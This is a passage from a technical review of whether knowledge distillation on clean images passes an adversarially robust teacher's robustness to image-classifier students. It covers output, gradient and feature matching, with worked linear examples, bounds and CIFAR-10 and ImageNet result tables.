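Two of the original results also make vanishing gradients an unlikely explanation for the 38.21%. The MobileNetV2 student distilled from the same kind of teacher at a temperature of 1, where no scaling could inflate its logits, still had 35.44% robust accuracy. The same PGD attack also reduced the ordinary teacher's student to 0.0%, even though that student was distilled at a temperature of 30.

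The rerun also contains some evidence for inheritance. Even with the logits divided by 30, the VGG11's student kept 20.89% robust accuracy, close to half of its teacher's. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite a score of 0% for an ordinarily trained ResNet50 at half that attack radius, so the student gained some real robustness from its teacher, at least against AutoPGD.

The ResNet18's student gained very little robustness, though its teacher was the more robust of the two. Both students were only 1 to 2 points more accurate than their teachers on clean images, so that improvement would not have predicted which student would be robust, though it was the clue in the case of the 5.46% student.

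Awais and colleagues tested output-only distillation with the full AutoAttack, as a baseline for their own method. Their teacher was a robust WideResNet, and the student was a shallower network of the same family. They attacked it at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the same design trained in the ordinary way:

| Attack | Distilled student | Ordinarily trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 88.60% | 93.79% |
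| Fast gradient sign method | 27.37% | 5.34% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.12% | 0% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 0% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 7.31% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |

The student inherited a little resistance to the weakest attacks. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under the one-step attack and under Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. But 20 steps of PGD removed nearly all of its accuracy. PGD lowered the student's accuracy more than Square Attack did, so its gradients were probably not masked. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding student scored 67.19% on clean images, 0.23% under 20 steps of PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

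PGD alone was enough to produce these zeros, so the difference from the 2019 experiment must come from the networks or the training, not from AutoAttack exposing a weakness that PGD had missed. For the distillation term in their method, Awais and colleagues report a temperature of 10 and a weight of 0.95 on the soft labels. If they used the same settings for the baseline, about 5% of the weight went to the true labels, which had cut robust accuracy to 9.65% even with the ResNet18 teacher. WideResNet teachers had also passed on less robustness than the ResNet18 did. A score near zero is roughly what one would expect from those earlier results.

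Wu and colleagues also state that distillation fails to transfer robustness when the student matches the teacher only on clean images, citing Carlini and Wagner's attacks on defensive distillation. But the students in those attacks had an ordinary teacher with no robustness to transfer, so their failure is not evidence about robust teachers.

The most important missing result is an AutoAttack score for the ResNet18 teacher and its MobileNetV2 student at α = 1. Goldblum and colleagues tried stronger attacks, including 1,000-step PGD, but they report the results for networks trained on attacked images, not for the students trained only on clean ones. Nobody appears to have published the AutoAttack score since.

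A modest drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack would be normal. In tests by Awais and colleagues, an adversarially trained network scored 47.55% under 20 steps of PGD and 44.51% under AutoAttack. A similar drop of 3 points would leave the MobileNetV2 student at about 35%, which would still be strong evidence of inheritance. But the adversarially trained network had seen attacked images during training, and a student that never saw one could lose much more.

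## Why can matching a teacher on clean inputs affect behaviour on attacked ones?

A student distilled on clean inputs sees only the teacher's outputs on ordinary images, but if the teacher is simple enough, a small number of outputs determines its output on every input. Ojha and colleagues make this argument for a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its m input values by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and picks one of two classes according to the sign of the total.

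A true label says only which side of zero the total should fall on, and many different weights satisfy that. A teacher's output is an exact number, so it gives the student an equation:

$$w_{\text{student}} \cdot x + b_{\text{student}} = w_{\text{teacher}} \cdot x + b_{\text{teacher}}$$

The student has to learn m weights and one bias. If it matches the teacher on m + 1 inputs that give independent equations, the only solution is the teacher's own weights and bias. The student then gives the same output as the teacher on every input, including attacked ones.

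### A worked example

Suppose the teacher and student are both classifiers with two input values, weights w₁ and w₂, and no bias. The teacher's weights are (1, 5), so its outputs on the clean training inputs (2, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 and −1. To match these outputs, the student's w₁ must equal 1. Training never changes the student's w₂, because the second value of both inputs is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the student's error.

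An attacker now changes (2, 0) to (2, −0.5). The teacher's output falls from 2 to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so its answer flips. If the student's w₂ started at 0, its output stays at 2 and the attack fails. Adding the clean input (1, 1) to the training set, where the teacher's output is 6, forces the student's w₂ to 5, and the same attack then works on the student. Training on the true labels would not have forced this change, since a student with weights (1, 0) already classifies all three training inputs correctly.

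The same reasoning applies to a robust teacher with weights (1, 0):

| Teacher's weights | Clean inputs | Student's w₂, start → end | Teacher's output on (2, −0.5) | Student's output on (2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (2, 0), (−1, 0) | 0 → 0 | −0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 5) | (2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) | 0 → 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0), (−1, 0) | 5 → 5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) | 5 → 0 | 2 | 2 |

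In the third row, the student matches a robust teacher perfectly on the clean inputs, but the attack still fools the student. Inheriting either vulnerability or robustness depends on whether the clean data constrain the student in the direction the attacker uses.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version for linear students without a bias that train on soft labels in very small steps. A student that starts with all its weights at zero recovers the teacher's weights exactly once it has at least as many inputs as there are input values. With fewer inputs, it learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions the inputs cover. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to any starting weights:

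$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{start}} + P\,(w_{\text{teacher}} - w_{\text{start}})$$

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the directions covered by the training inputs and discards the rest.

CIFAR-10 has more than enough images to determine a linear student, but training can still leave the student's weights wrong in directions where the images vary very little. Each image has 3,072 values, so 3,073 independent images would determine a linear student with a bias, and the training set has 50,000. Suppose, though, that the extra input in the example were (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 1). A student with w₂ = 0 would then miss the teacher's output by only 0.05. With a squared-error loss, w₂ would approach 5 roughly ten thousand times more slowly, and in practice training would stop long before w₂ reached 5. Attacks on images often exploit directions in which ordinary photographs vary very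 little.

### How far does agreement spread in a real network?

A deep network's input gradient changes from one image to the next, so matching the teacher on one image does not determine how the student responds to changes in another. Shao and colleagues point out that even a perfect match on the training images does not guarantee a match on nearby images. The difference between the student's output and the teacher's can be zero at every training image and still have a steep slope there, in which case a small change by an attacker can make the outputs differ sharply.

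A trained network is not an arbitrary function, though, and its answers on some images usually affect its answers on others. Ojha and colleagues tested how far this effect reaches. Their teacher learned three kinds of handwritten digits: plain ones from MNIST, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of photographs (MNIST-M). The students saw only the plain digits. To compare a student with the teacher, they picked three images of one kind, had both networks classify points on the plane passing through them, and measured how much the two sets of predictions overlapped. A score of 1 means identical predictions, and each figure is an average over 50 planes:

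| Digits | Independent | Soft labels | Hint | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| MNIST-M | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

Distillation hardly changed the overlap on plain digits, but on coloured digits, which no student was trained on, matching the teacher's soft labels raised it from 0.416 to 0.671. Ojha and colleagues' explanation is that a teacher's output reflects how far an input is from the teacher's decision boundary, so a student that reproduces many of these distances must have a boundary in roughly the same place.

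The measurement supports the linear argument only indirectly. The distilled students had also become more accurate on the unfamiliar digits, and two networks that are both right will overlap more, even if their boundaries differ elsewhere. The planes also pass through clean images, and each covers only two directions out of hundreds, so an attack would normally leave the plane. Nobody appears to have measured the same overlap along the directions that attacks on the teacher take.

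### Students often fail to match their teachers

The linear argument also assumes that the student matches the teacher on its training inputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that it often doesn't, even when the student has the same architecture and trains only on the teacher's outputs. They distilled one ResNet-56 into another on CIFAR-100 and added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. The two networks still chose the same class on fewer than 80% of test images.

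The best of many augmentation methods reached 86% agreement between the student and its teacher, an ensemble of five ResNet-56s. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so most of that agreement is common to any two accurate networks.

One of two explanations Stanton and colleagues considered is that the student might have too little data to identify the teacher's function, as in the first and third rows of the worked example. This seemed to be the main obstacle for a small digit classifier, which agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training images. On CIFAR-100, more data helped only a little.

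The other explanation is that training fails to find weights that match the teacher. When a ResNet-20 was distilled into an identical network, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, since the student could have copied the teacher's weights. When the student started at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it reached nearly 100% agreement if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but got stuck at a worse solution if the share was 25% or less. A linear student can't get stuck this way, because its loss has no local minima worse than the best solution.

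This undermines the linear argument as a literal account of deep networks. It does not rule out inheritance, because a student's agreement with its teacher on clean images does not determine whether it shares the teacher's vulnerability. In the worked example, a student with weights (1, 0) agrees with the teacher (1, 5) on every input whose second value is zero, but it resists the attack that fools the teacher. A student can also show its teacher's influence mainly on unusual inputs. In the ImageNet tests by Ojha and colleagues, distillation barely raised agreement on ordinary photographs, but some methods raised a ResNet18's agreement with VGG19 from 12% to 30% or more on images reduced to their edges.

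The evidence on temperature is less settled. Stanton and colleagues found that students agreed more closely with their teachers at a temperature of 4 than at 1, but Mason-Williams and colleagues report that raising the temperature significantly reduced the resemblance. The loss function may explain the conflict. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept some weight on the true labels, and the loss printed in their paper has no factor of T², so a higher temperature would also have reduced the teacher's share of the training signal.

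### A bound on the gap between student and teacher

If the student matches its teacher only approximately, how differently can the two behave under attack? Shao and colleagues derived a limit that holds for any two classifiers and any method of distillation. Write ℓ for a network's classification loss on an image with its true label, and δ for the attacker's change. The student's loss on the attacked image is its clean loss, plus the change that its input gradient predicts, plus a remainder r:

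$$\ell_s(x+\delta) = \ell_s(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla \ell_s(x) + r_s(\delta)$$

The remainder would be zero if the loss were a straight slope around the image. Let γ be the largest size of the remainder for any change within the attack radius. It measures how far the network departs from local linearity. The teacher's loss has the same form, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\ell_s(x+\delta)-\ell_t(x+\delta) = \bigl[\ell_s(x)-\ell_t(x)\bigr] + \delta\cdot\bigl[\nabla \ell_s(x)-\nabla \ell_t(x)\bigr] + r_s(\delta) - r_t(\delta)$$

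Losses are never negative, so the first bracket is at most the sum of the two clean losses. The gradient term is at most the length of δ times the length of the difference between the gradients. Replacing each term with its largest possible size gives the bound:

$$\left|\ell_s(x+\delta)-\ell_t(x+\delta)\right| \le \ell_s(x)+\ell_t(x) + \|\delta\|\,\|\nabla \ell_s(x)-\nabla \ell_t(x)\| + \gamma_s+\gamma_t$$

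Clean-input distillation acts directly only on the clean losses. Shao and colleagues measured the student's terms on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using MobileNetV2 students and the TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher. They report the gradient difference as a Euclidean length. An attack that changes each of 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the table multiplies the reported differences by that number:

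| Student | Clean loss | Gradient term, at most | Departure from linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 | 7.1 | 21.7 |
| Clean-input distillation | 0.22 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Distillation that also matches input gradients | 0.24 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| ARD | 0.26 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Clean-input distillation produced the lowest clean loss of the four, but the student's loss departed from linearity by about three times the largest possible gradient term. The loss therefore curves sharply upwards somewhere between the clean image and the edge of the attack radius, where distillation did not train the student to match the teacher.

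The same row also contains evidence of inheritance. The student distilled on clean inputs had roughly half the independent student's gradient difference and departure from linearity, although the distillation loss includes neither. At a radius of 4/255, its departure from linearity was 6.0, compared with 12.4 for the independent student. This fits the distilled student's accuracy under attack, which was well above the independent student's at small radii but only slightly above it at 8/255.

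The bound is much too loose to guarantee that a student is robust. A classifier is certain to be right when its loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has a probability above one half. The student's terms alone add up to about 14 for clean-input distillation and 4 for ARD, and the paper doesn't report the teacher's terms. The departure from linearity also isn't an independent cause of vulnerability, because it has to be large whenever an attack raises the loss much more than the input gradient predicts. Measuring it is useful mainly for showing that matching the teacher at the clean image leaves most of the student's behaviour within the radius unconstrained.

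### Fragile features

The bound doesn't explain why a teacher is weak in particular directions, or why an independent network is often weak in the same ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary training data contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using these patterns.

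They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

The fragile features, which they call non-robust, are useful but not robustly useful.

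A simple case shows why a network would rely heavily on them. Suppose the inputs of two classes scatter around opposite averages, μ and −μ, and each input value i varies independently with variance σᵢ². The most accurate classifier gives value i a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ². A value that hardly varies can therefore get a large weight even if its average differs only slightly between the classes. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0.05 and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the best weights are (1, 5), the same as the vulnerable teacher's in the worked example.

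That classifier is right 87% of the time on clean inputs. An attacker who can move each value by 0.5 cuts its accuracy to 6%, because 0.5 is five standard deviations of the value with the larger weight. A classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores that value and scores 84% on clean inputs and 69% under attack.

To look for such features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. Networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random. They classified 43.7% correctly when all images of one class were given the same wrong label, which made the visible object a consistent cue to the wrong answer. Guessing would give about 10%, so the small changes must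 have contained patterns that also help with unaltered images.

Another experiment comes closer to showing inheritance. For each training image, the researchers adjusted an unrelated image until the last layer of features in a robust network responded to both images in nearly the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a classifier with good robust accuracy. When the researchers used a non-robust network to make the images, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore passed from one network to another through training images, with no attacks during the new network's training. But this isn't clean-input distillation, because the robust network shaped the images.

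### What the account predicts for students

If fragile features come from the data, independent networks should learn many of the same ones. That would explain why a teacher's adversarial examples fool so many networks that weren't distilled from it. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this. Among five network designs, those that learned most from images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50 were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

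Soft labels add information about how much the teacher relies on each feature. In the two-value example, the fragile value accounts for a fifth of the variation in the vulnerable teacher's outputs on clean inputs, so a student that ignored it would match those outputs noticeably worse. Students of an ordinary teacher should therefore share more of its weaknesses than independent students do. The higher fooling rates for convolutional teachers fit this prediction.

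A robust teacher's outputs depend little on fragile features, so a student doesn't need those features to match them, but they do help it predict the true labels. Suppose a linear student in the two-value example minimises its squared error on a weighted average of the robust teacher's output and the true label. With all the weight on the teacher (α = 1), the student's weights are (1, 0) and its accuracy under attack is 69%. This accuracy falls to 67% at α = 0.95, 42% at α = 0.5, and 6% with true labels alone. The student's robustness also fell in the CIFAR-10 sweep, but far more abruptly, with a small weight on true labels removing most of it. The same reasoning would apply to the soft labels of a teacher that has memorised its training images.

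### Objections to the account

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argued that the alterations in the relabelling experiment also add faint traces of robust features, and that these traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the version with consistent wrong labels, where the visible features of each image point to the wrong answer.

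In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier instead of patterns in the data, and designed them not to transfer to other classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network trained on these examples did not learn to classify ordinary images. They accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are enough to make ordinary networks vulnerable.

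Later work has not settled how much each source contributes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns extracted from supervised networks are truly useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories, separating attacks that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

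These two kinds of weakness should pass to students differently. A student can learn a fragile feature from the data with or without a teacher, so independent students would share much of that vulnerability. A student could inherit a blind spot specific to the teacher's weights only through the teacher's outputs, and only if the blind spot affects those outputs on clean images. The images that fooled copies of a classifier much more often than independent models suggest that copies do inherit some of these blind spots, although the images could instead exploit fragile features that the original used unusually heavily. Attacking a second teacher of the same design would help distinguish these explanations, but the ImageNet tests lacked this control.

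## Does matching the teacher's gradients or features carry more robustness than matching its outputs?

Matching a robust teacher's input gradients or internal features usually produces a more robust student than matching its outputs, even when the student trains only on clean images. Gradient matching helps mainly against small changes to the input, and much of the benefit may come from making the student smoother, regardless of which teacher it learns from. Feature matching has produced students about as robust as adversarially trained networks at the usual attack radius, but it works poorly when the student is much simpler than its teacher.

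### How gradient matching works

A teacher's outputs on clean images don't tell the student how fast its loss should rise when an attacker changes the image. Shao and colleagues added this information to the distillation loss in a method they call knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment, or KDIGA. If ℓ is a network's classification loss on a clean image with its true label, the student minimises

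$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\ell_s(x) + \lambda_2\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,q^{\text{student}}\right) + \lambda_3\,\|\nabla_x \ell_s(x) - \nabla_x \ell_t(x)\|_2$$

The first two terms are ordinary distillation, and each had a weight of 0.5. The third penalises any difference between the two input gradients. A training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of clean images through both networks and compute their classification losses.
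2. Differentiate each loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the two input gradients.
3. Add up the three terms.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the student's weights and update them, leaving the teacher unchanged.

No step alters an image, so the student never sees an adversarial example. The last step takes a lot of compute because it differentiates a gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that a similar method without a teacher takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three-step PGD. KDIGA needs about two more passes for the teacher.

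On CIFAR-10, gradient matching raised a MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 5.97% to 17.81% and its clean accuracy from 92.56% to 93.03%. The teacher was the TRADES-trained WideResNet that Goldblum and colleagues had probably used too. Their MobileNetV2 student, trained only to match the teacher's outputs and not the true labels, reached 21.69% robust accuracy but only 85.6% clean accuracy. Gradient matching thus produced a less robust student than output matching alone, but it let the student keep training on the true labels and so keep its high clean accuracy.

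The ImageNet results show a larger gain and a larger cost. The teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet50 and both students were ResNet18s:

| Attack radius | Teacher | Student, outputs only | Student, outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 63.1% | 66.3% | 54.2% |
| 0.001 | 61.9% | 25.7% | 48.2% |
| 0.003 | 59.4% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.005 | 57.2% | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| 0.01 | 49.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% |

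Clean accuracy fell by 12 points here, perhaps because the coefficient on the gradient term was about a hundred times larger than on CIFAR-10. The student also kept less of its teacher's robust accuracy as the perturbation radius grew: 78% at 0.001, 63% at 0.003 and 19% at 0.01. The largest radius in the table, 0.01, is about 2.6/255, which is below the 4/255 that researchers normally use on ImageNet.

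Using a bigger student did not solve the problem. A ResNet50 student, the same architecture as the teacher, scored 12.4% at 0.01, and a ResNet101 student scored 12.7%.

### Is a perfect student as robust as its teacher?

Shao and colleagues also offer a proof that gradient matching preserves robustness. Suppose that no change within a radius δ alters the teacher's answer on an image. Their proposition says that a student trained with KDIGA will be at least as robust, under two assumptions. The student must be perfect, meaning that its distillation loss is exactly zero, and both networks must behave linearly throughout the attack radius. If the student's outputs f and their gradients g equal the teacher's at the clean image, then for any change ε within the radius

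$$f_s(x+\varepsilon) = f_s(x) + \varepsilon\cdot g_s(x) = f_t(x) + \varepsilon\cdot g_t(x) = f_t(x+\varepsilon)$$

The argument is sound if every output has the same gradient in both networks. However, KDIGA does not match those gradients. It matches the gradient of the loss, which is a single weighted sum of them:

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here z is a logit, p is a probability, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Zero loss requires the student to give the true class a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite logits. If the student could reach zero loss, every weight in the sum would be zero, and the gradient term would vanish however steep the logits were. The proof assumes that the weights are not all zero, which contradicts the assumption of a perfect student.

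The proof still fails when that assumption is relaxed, because different logit gradients can give the same sum. For example, suppose there are three classes and a single input value. The teacher's logits are 1.1, 0 and 0 and do not change near the input, so its probabilities are about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The student has the same logits at the input, but its second logit rises by 10 per unit increase in the input and its third falls by 10. If the first class is correct, the student's loss gradient is 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, the same as the teacher's. Yet increasing the input by 0.2 raises the student's second logit to 2 and changes its answer. Both networks are linear and match in everything KDIGA compares, but only the teacher is robust.

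This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss gradient determines the difference between the two logits' gradients. To prevent it with more classes, a method would have to match the gradients of all the differences between logits, which would take up to 999 gradient comparisons per image on ImageNet.

The linearity assumption is also doubtful. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and makes the network piecewise linear, but a linear piece isn't guaranteed to be as wide as the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, the KDIGA student's loss deviated from linear by up to 2.6 on average at a radius of 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255. This doesn't test the assumption directly, because the loss can curve even when the logits are linear. Vision transformers mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no linear pieces, so the assumption holds for them only approximately,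 and only when the radius is very small.

### Can a student be more robust than its teacher?

Shao and colleagues report that some KDIGA students were more robust than their teachers. Most of these students learned from vision transformers that had not been adversarially trained. The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 0.003 for five teachers and their ResNet18 students. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer from a different family than the three ViTs.

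| Teacher | Teacher, PGD | Student, PGD | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ordinary | 24.6% | 32.7% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| ViT-B, ordinary | 14.6% | 26.6% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 23.4% | 28.6% | 8.5% | 19.1% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 17.6% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 23.7% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 59.4% | 37.5% | 42.5% | 31.9% |

AutoAttack lowered every score, but the students of ordinary transformers still beat their teachers by at least 10 points. An ordinarily trained ResNet18 scored 0.4% under AutoAttack, so gradient masking does not explain the gains. The gains are limited to small radii, though. At a radius of 0.01, none of these four students scored above 0.7% under AutoAttack, and the robust ResNet50's student scored 3.9%, down from 9.2% under PGD.

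Some of the teachers' scores may be unreliable. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001 cut DeiT-S's accuracy from 48.9% to 0.4%, but lowered the three ViTs' accuracy by less than 10 points. The paper also lists two different clean accuracies for DeiT-S, so one of its entries may be wrong. The robust ResNet50's AutoAttack scores at the four radii (47.5%, 42.5%, 35.0% and 30.0%) are all multiples of 2.5, which would be unlikely with the stated 1,000 test images and suggests a sample as small as 40.

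One student, a ViT-S already trained on ImageNet before distillation, did beat the robust ResNet50 teacher under PGD, scoring 65.3% at 0.001 against the teacher's 61.9%. However, it was also much more accurate on clean images (77.7% against 63.1%). The attack lowered the student's accuracy by 12 points and the teacher's by about 1, so the student scored higher because it started out more accurate, even though it was less resistant to the attack. Still, distillation more than doubled the ViT-S's PGD accuracy at 0.003, from 24.6% to 50.4%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 6.0% for the same model before distillation.

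### Inheritance or smoothing?

A student can't inherit robustness that its teacher lacks, so the students of ordinary transformers must have gained some of their robustness in another way. The most likely explanation is that matching gradients makes the student's gradients smaller. To a first approximation, an attacker who can change every pixel value by ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this sum on 10,000 ImageNet images and found that it averaged 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. If a teacher's gradient is about 2% as large as the student's, shrinking the student's gradient removes most of the difference between them, whichever direction the teacher's gradient points in.

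Ordinary teachers can have small input gradients too, at least on their training images. As in defensive distillation, the gradient nearly vanishes when a network is right and very confident, as large networks often are on images they trained on. Matching such a teacher's gradients would be close to penalising the size of the student's gradients. This is a guess, because Shao and colleagues don't report how large their teachers' gradients were on the training images.

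If shrinking the gradient is enough, the teacher should be unnecessary. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by training a network on clean images with a loss that simply adds a penalty on gradient size:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

Here σ is a constant that accounts for pixel scaling. They applied it to a Swin transformer already trained on ImageNet. The network scored 51.58% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the same architecture with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was about 77% for both. The network had no teacher, and it resisted much larger pixel changes than any of the KDIGA students.

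*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) claimed that a gradient penalty could compete with adversarial training, but other early results were mixed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace the failures to ReLU. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. When they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function and retrained, the same architecture came very close to adversarial training.

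The teacher may still contribute despite that result. Standard ResNets use ReLU, and KDIGA made them moderately robust where a plain penalty on gradient size had failed, though the two experiments used different attack radii and penalty strengths. The robust ResNet50 was also a better teacher than the ordinary ViT-S at all but the smallest radius. Under PGD, its ResNet18 student led by 5 points at 0.003 and 8.5 points at 0.005. Those leads are much smaller than the 36 and 26.5 points that gradient matching added for the robust teacher's student at the same radii. The two teachers also differ in design and clean accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness. A cleaner experiment would train three identical students, one to match the gradients of a robust ResNet50, one to match those of an ordinary ResNet50, and one to push its gradients toward zero.

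The gradient's pattern matters as well as its size. A robust network's input gradient looks like a faint outline of the image, while an ordinary network's looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gained substantial robustness just by concentrating the gradient on the image's edges, without penalising its size. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that training classifiers to have gradients that make sense to people also made them more robust. A teacher could supply this pattern, but these experiments show that it can also come from other sources.

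### Copying the general look of a gradient

*What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) introduced an earlier method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), which trains the student to match both the overall appearance and the exact values of its teacher's input gradients. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between the student and a third network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's, and the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator can't tell from the teacher's. The student also learns from the true labels and from a squared-difference penalty like KDIGA's gradient term. It trains only on clean images.

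The teacher can come from a different task. Chan and colleagues took an adversarially trained network, refitted its last layer to clean CIFAR-10 images, and used its gradients to train a larger student. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 as the number of PGD steps rises:

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of an MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 56.9% | 43.5% | not reported |
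| Student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, fixed resizing | 88.7% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned resizing | 93.2% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The 43.5% in the first row is probably far too high. The student's accuracy was still falling steeply between 10 and 20 attack steps, as it was for the student in the third row, which went on to lose most of its remaining robustness. The result would be remarkable if it held up, because the teacher was built for handwritten digits, and a version of it refitted to CIFAR-10 classified only 33.4% of clean images correctly and 0.12% under attack. The second row is more credible, because additional steps changed it little. The paper predates AutoAttack, so all of these figures are upper limits.

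Chan and colleagues explain the transfer with an upper bound that links robustness to how closely a network's gradient resembles the image. Passing this bound on to the student limits how robust the student can be but doesn't make it robust. The MNIST result is more consistent with smoothing than with inheritance, because the teacher had almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to pass on.

On CIFAR-100, the discriminator contributed most of the robustness gain. A student of a robust CIFAR-10 teacher had 21.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD when trained with both the discriminator and the squared-difference penalty, 16.0% without the penalty, and 3.9% without the discriminator. However, the discriminator lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 62.4%.

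### Matching features

Robust representation matching, by Vaishnavi and colleagues, works on the penultimate layer, whose features feed directly into the logits. If h stands for these features, the loss is, in outline,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\ell_s(x) + \left[1 - \cos\left(h_s(x),\, h_t(x)\right)\right]$$

The second term is zero when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The weight λ on the true labels was tiny (0.005 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment), but it couldn't be zero because the student's last layer learned only from the labels. All training images were clean.

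Under AutoPGD at 8/255, a ResNet50 student of a robust VGG11 had 49.30% accuracy, and a student of a robust ResNet18 had 48.67%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 had a similar 48.38%, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 85.5% compared with 76.2% and 80.3% for the students. Training a student took about half an hour, not counting the time to train the teacher. Adversarial training with the same software speed-ups took a little over three hours and reached 50.47%.

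The same paper compares feature matching with output matching under attacks of Euclidean length up to 1.0. ResNet50 students trained by feature matching had 47.24% and 46.18% robust accuracy, compared with 20.89% and 2.83% for those trained by output matching. The high training temperature may have put the output-matching students at a disadvantage.

Awais and colleagues avoid this problem and also tested their students with the full AutoAttack. Their method, MixACM, matches features after every main block of the network. Each block of a convolutional network produces a set of channels, which respond to different patterns in the image. For block i, MixACM takes the largest value in each channel to form a vector a, and compares the student's vector with the teacher's after scaling both to length 1:

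$$\mathcal{L}_i = \left\| \frac{a_i^{\text{teacher}}}{\|a_i^{\text{teacher}}\|} - \frac{a_i^{\text{student}}}{\|a_i^{\text{student}}\|} \right\|^2$$

The full method also matches the teacher's soft labels and trains on mixup images, which blend two clean photographs. On CIFAR-10 it gave a WideResNet student 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 90.76% on clean images. TRADES gave a network of the same design 53.08% and 84.92%. Leaving out parts of the method shows where the robustness came from:

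| What the student learned from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel features only | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel features and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel features and mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

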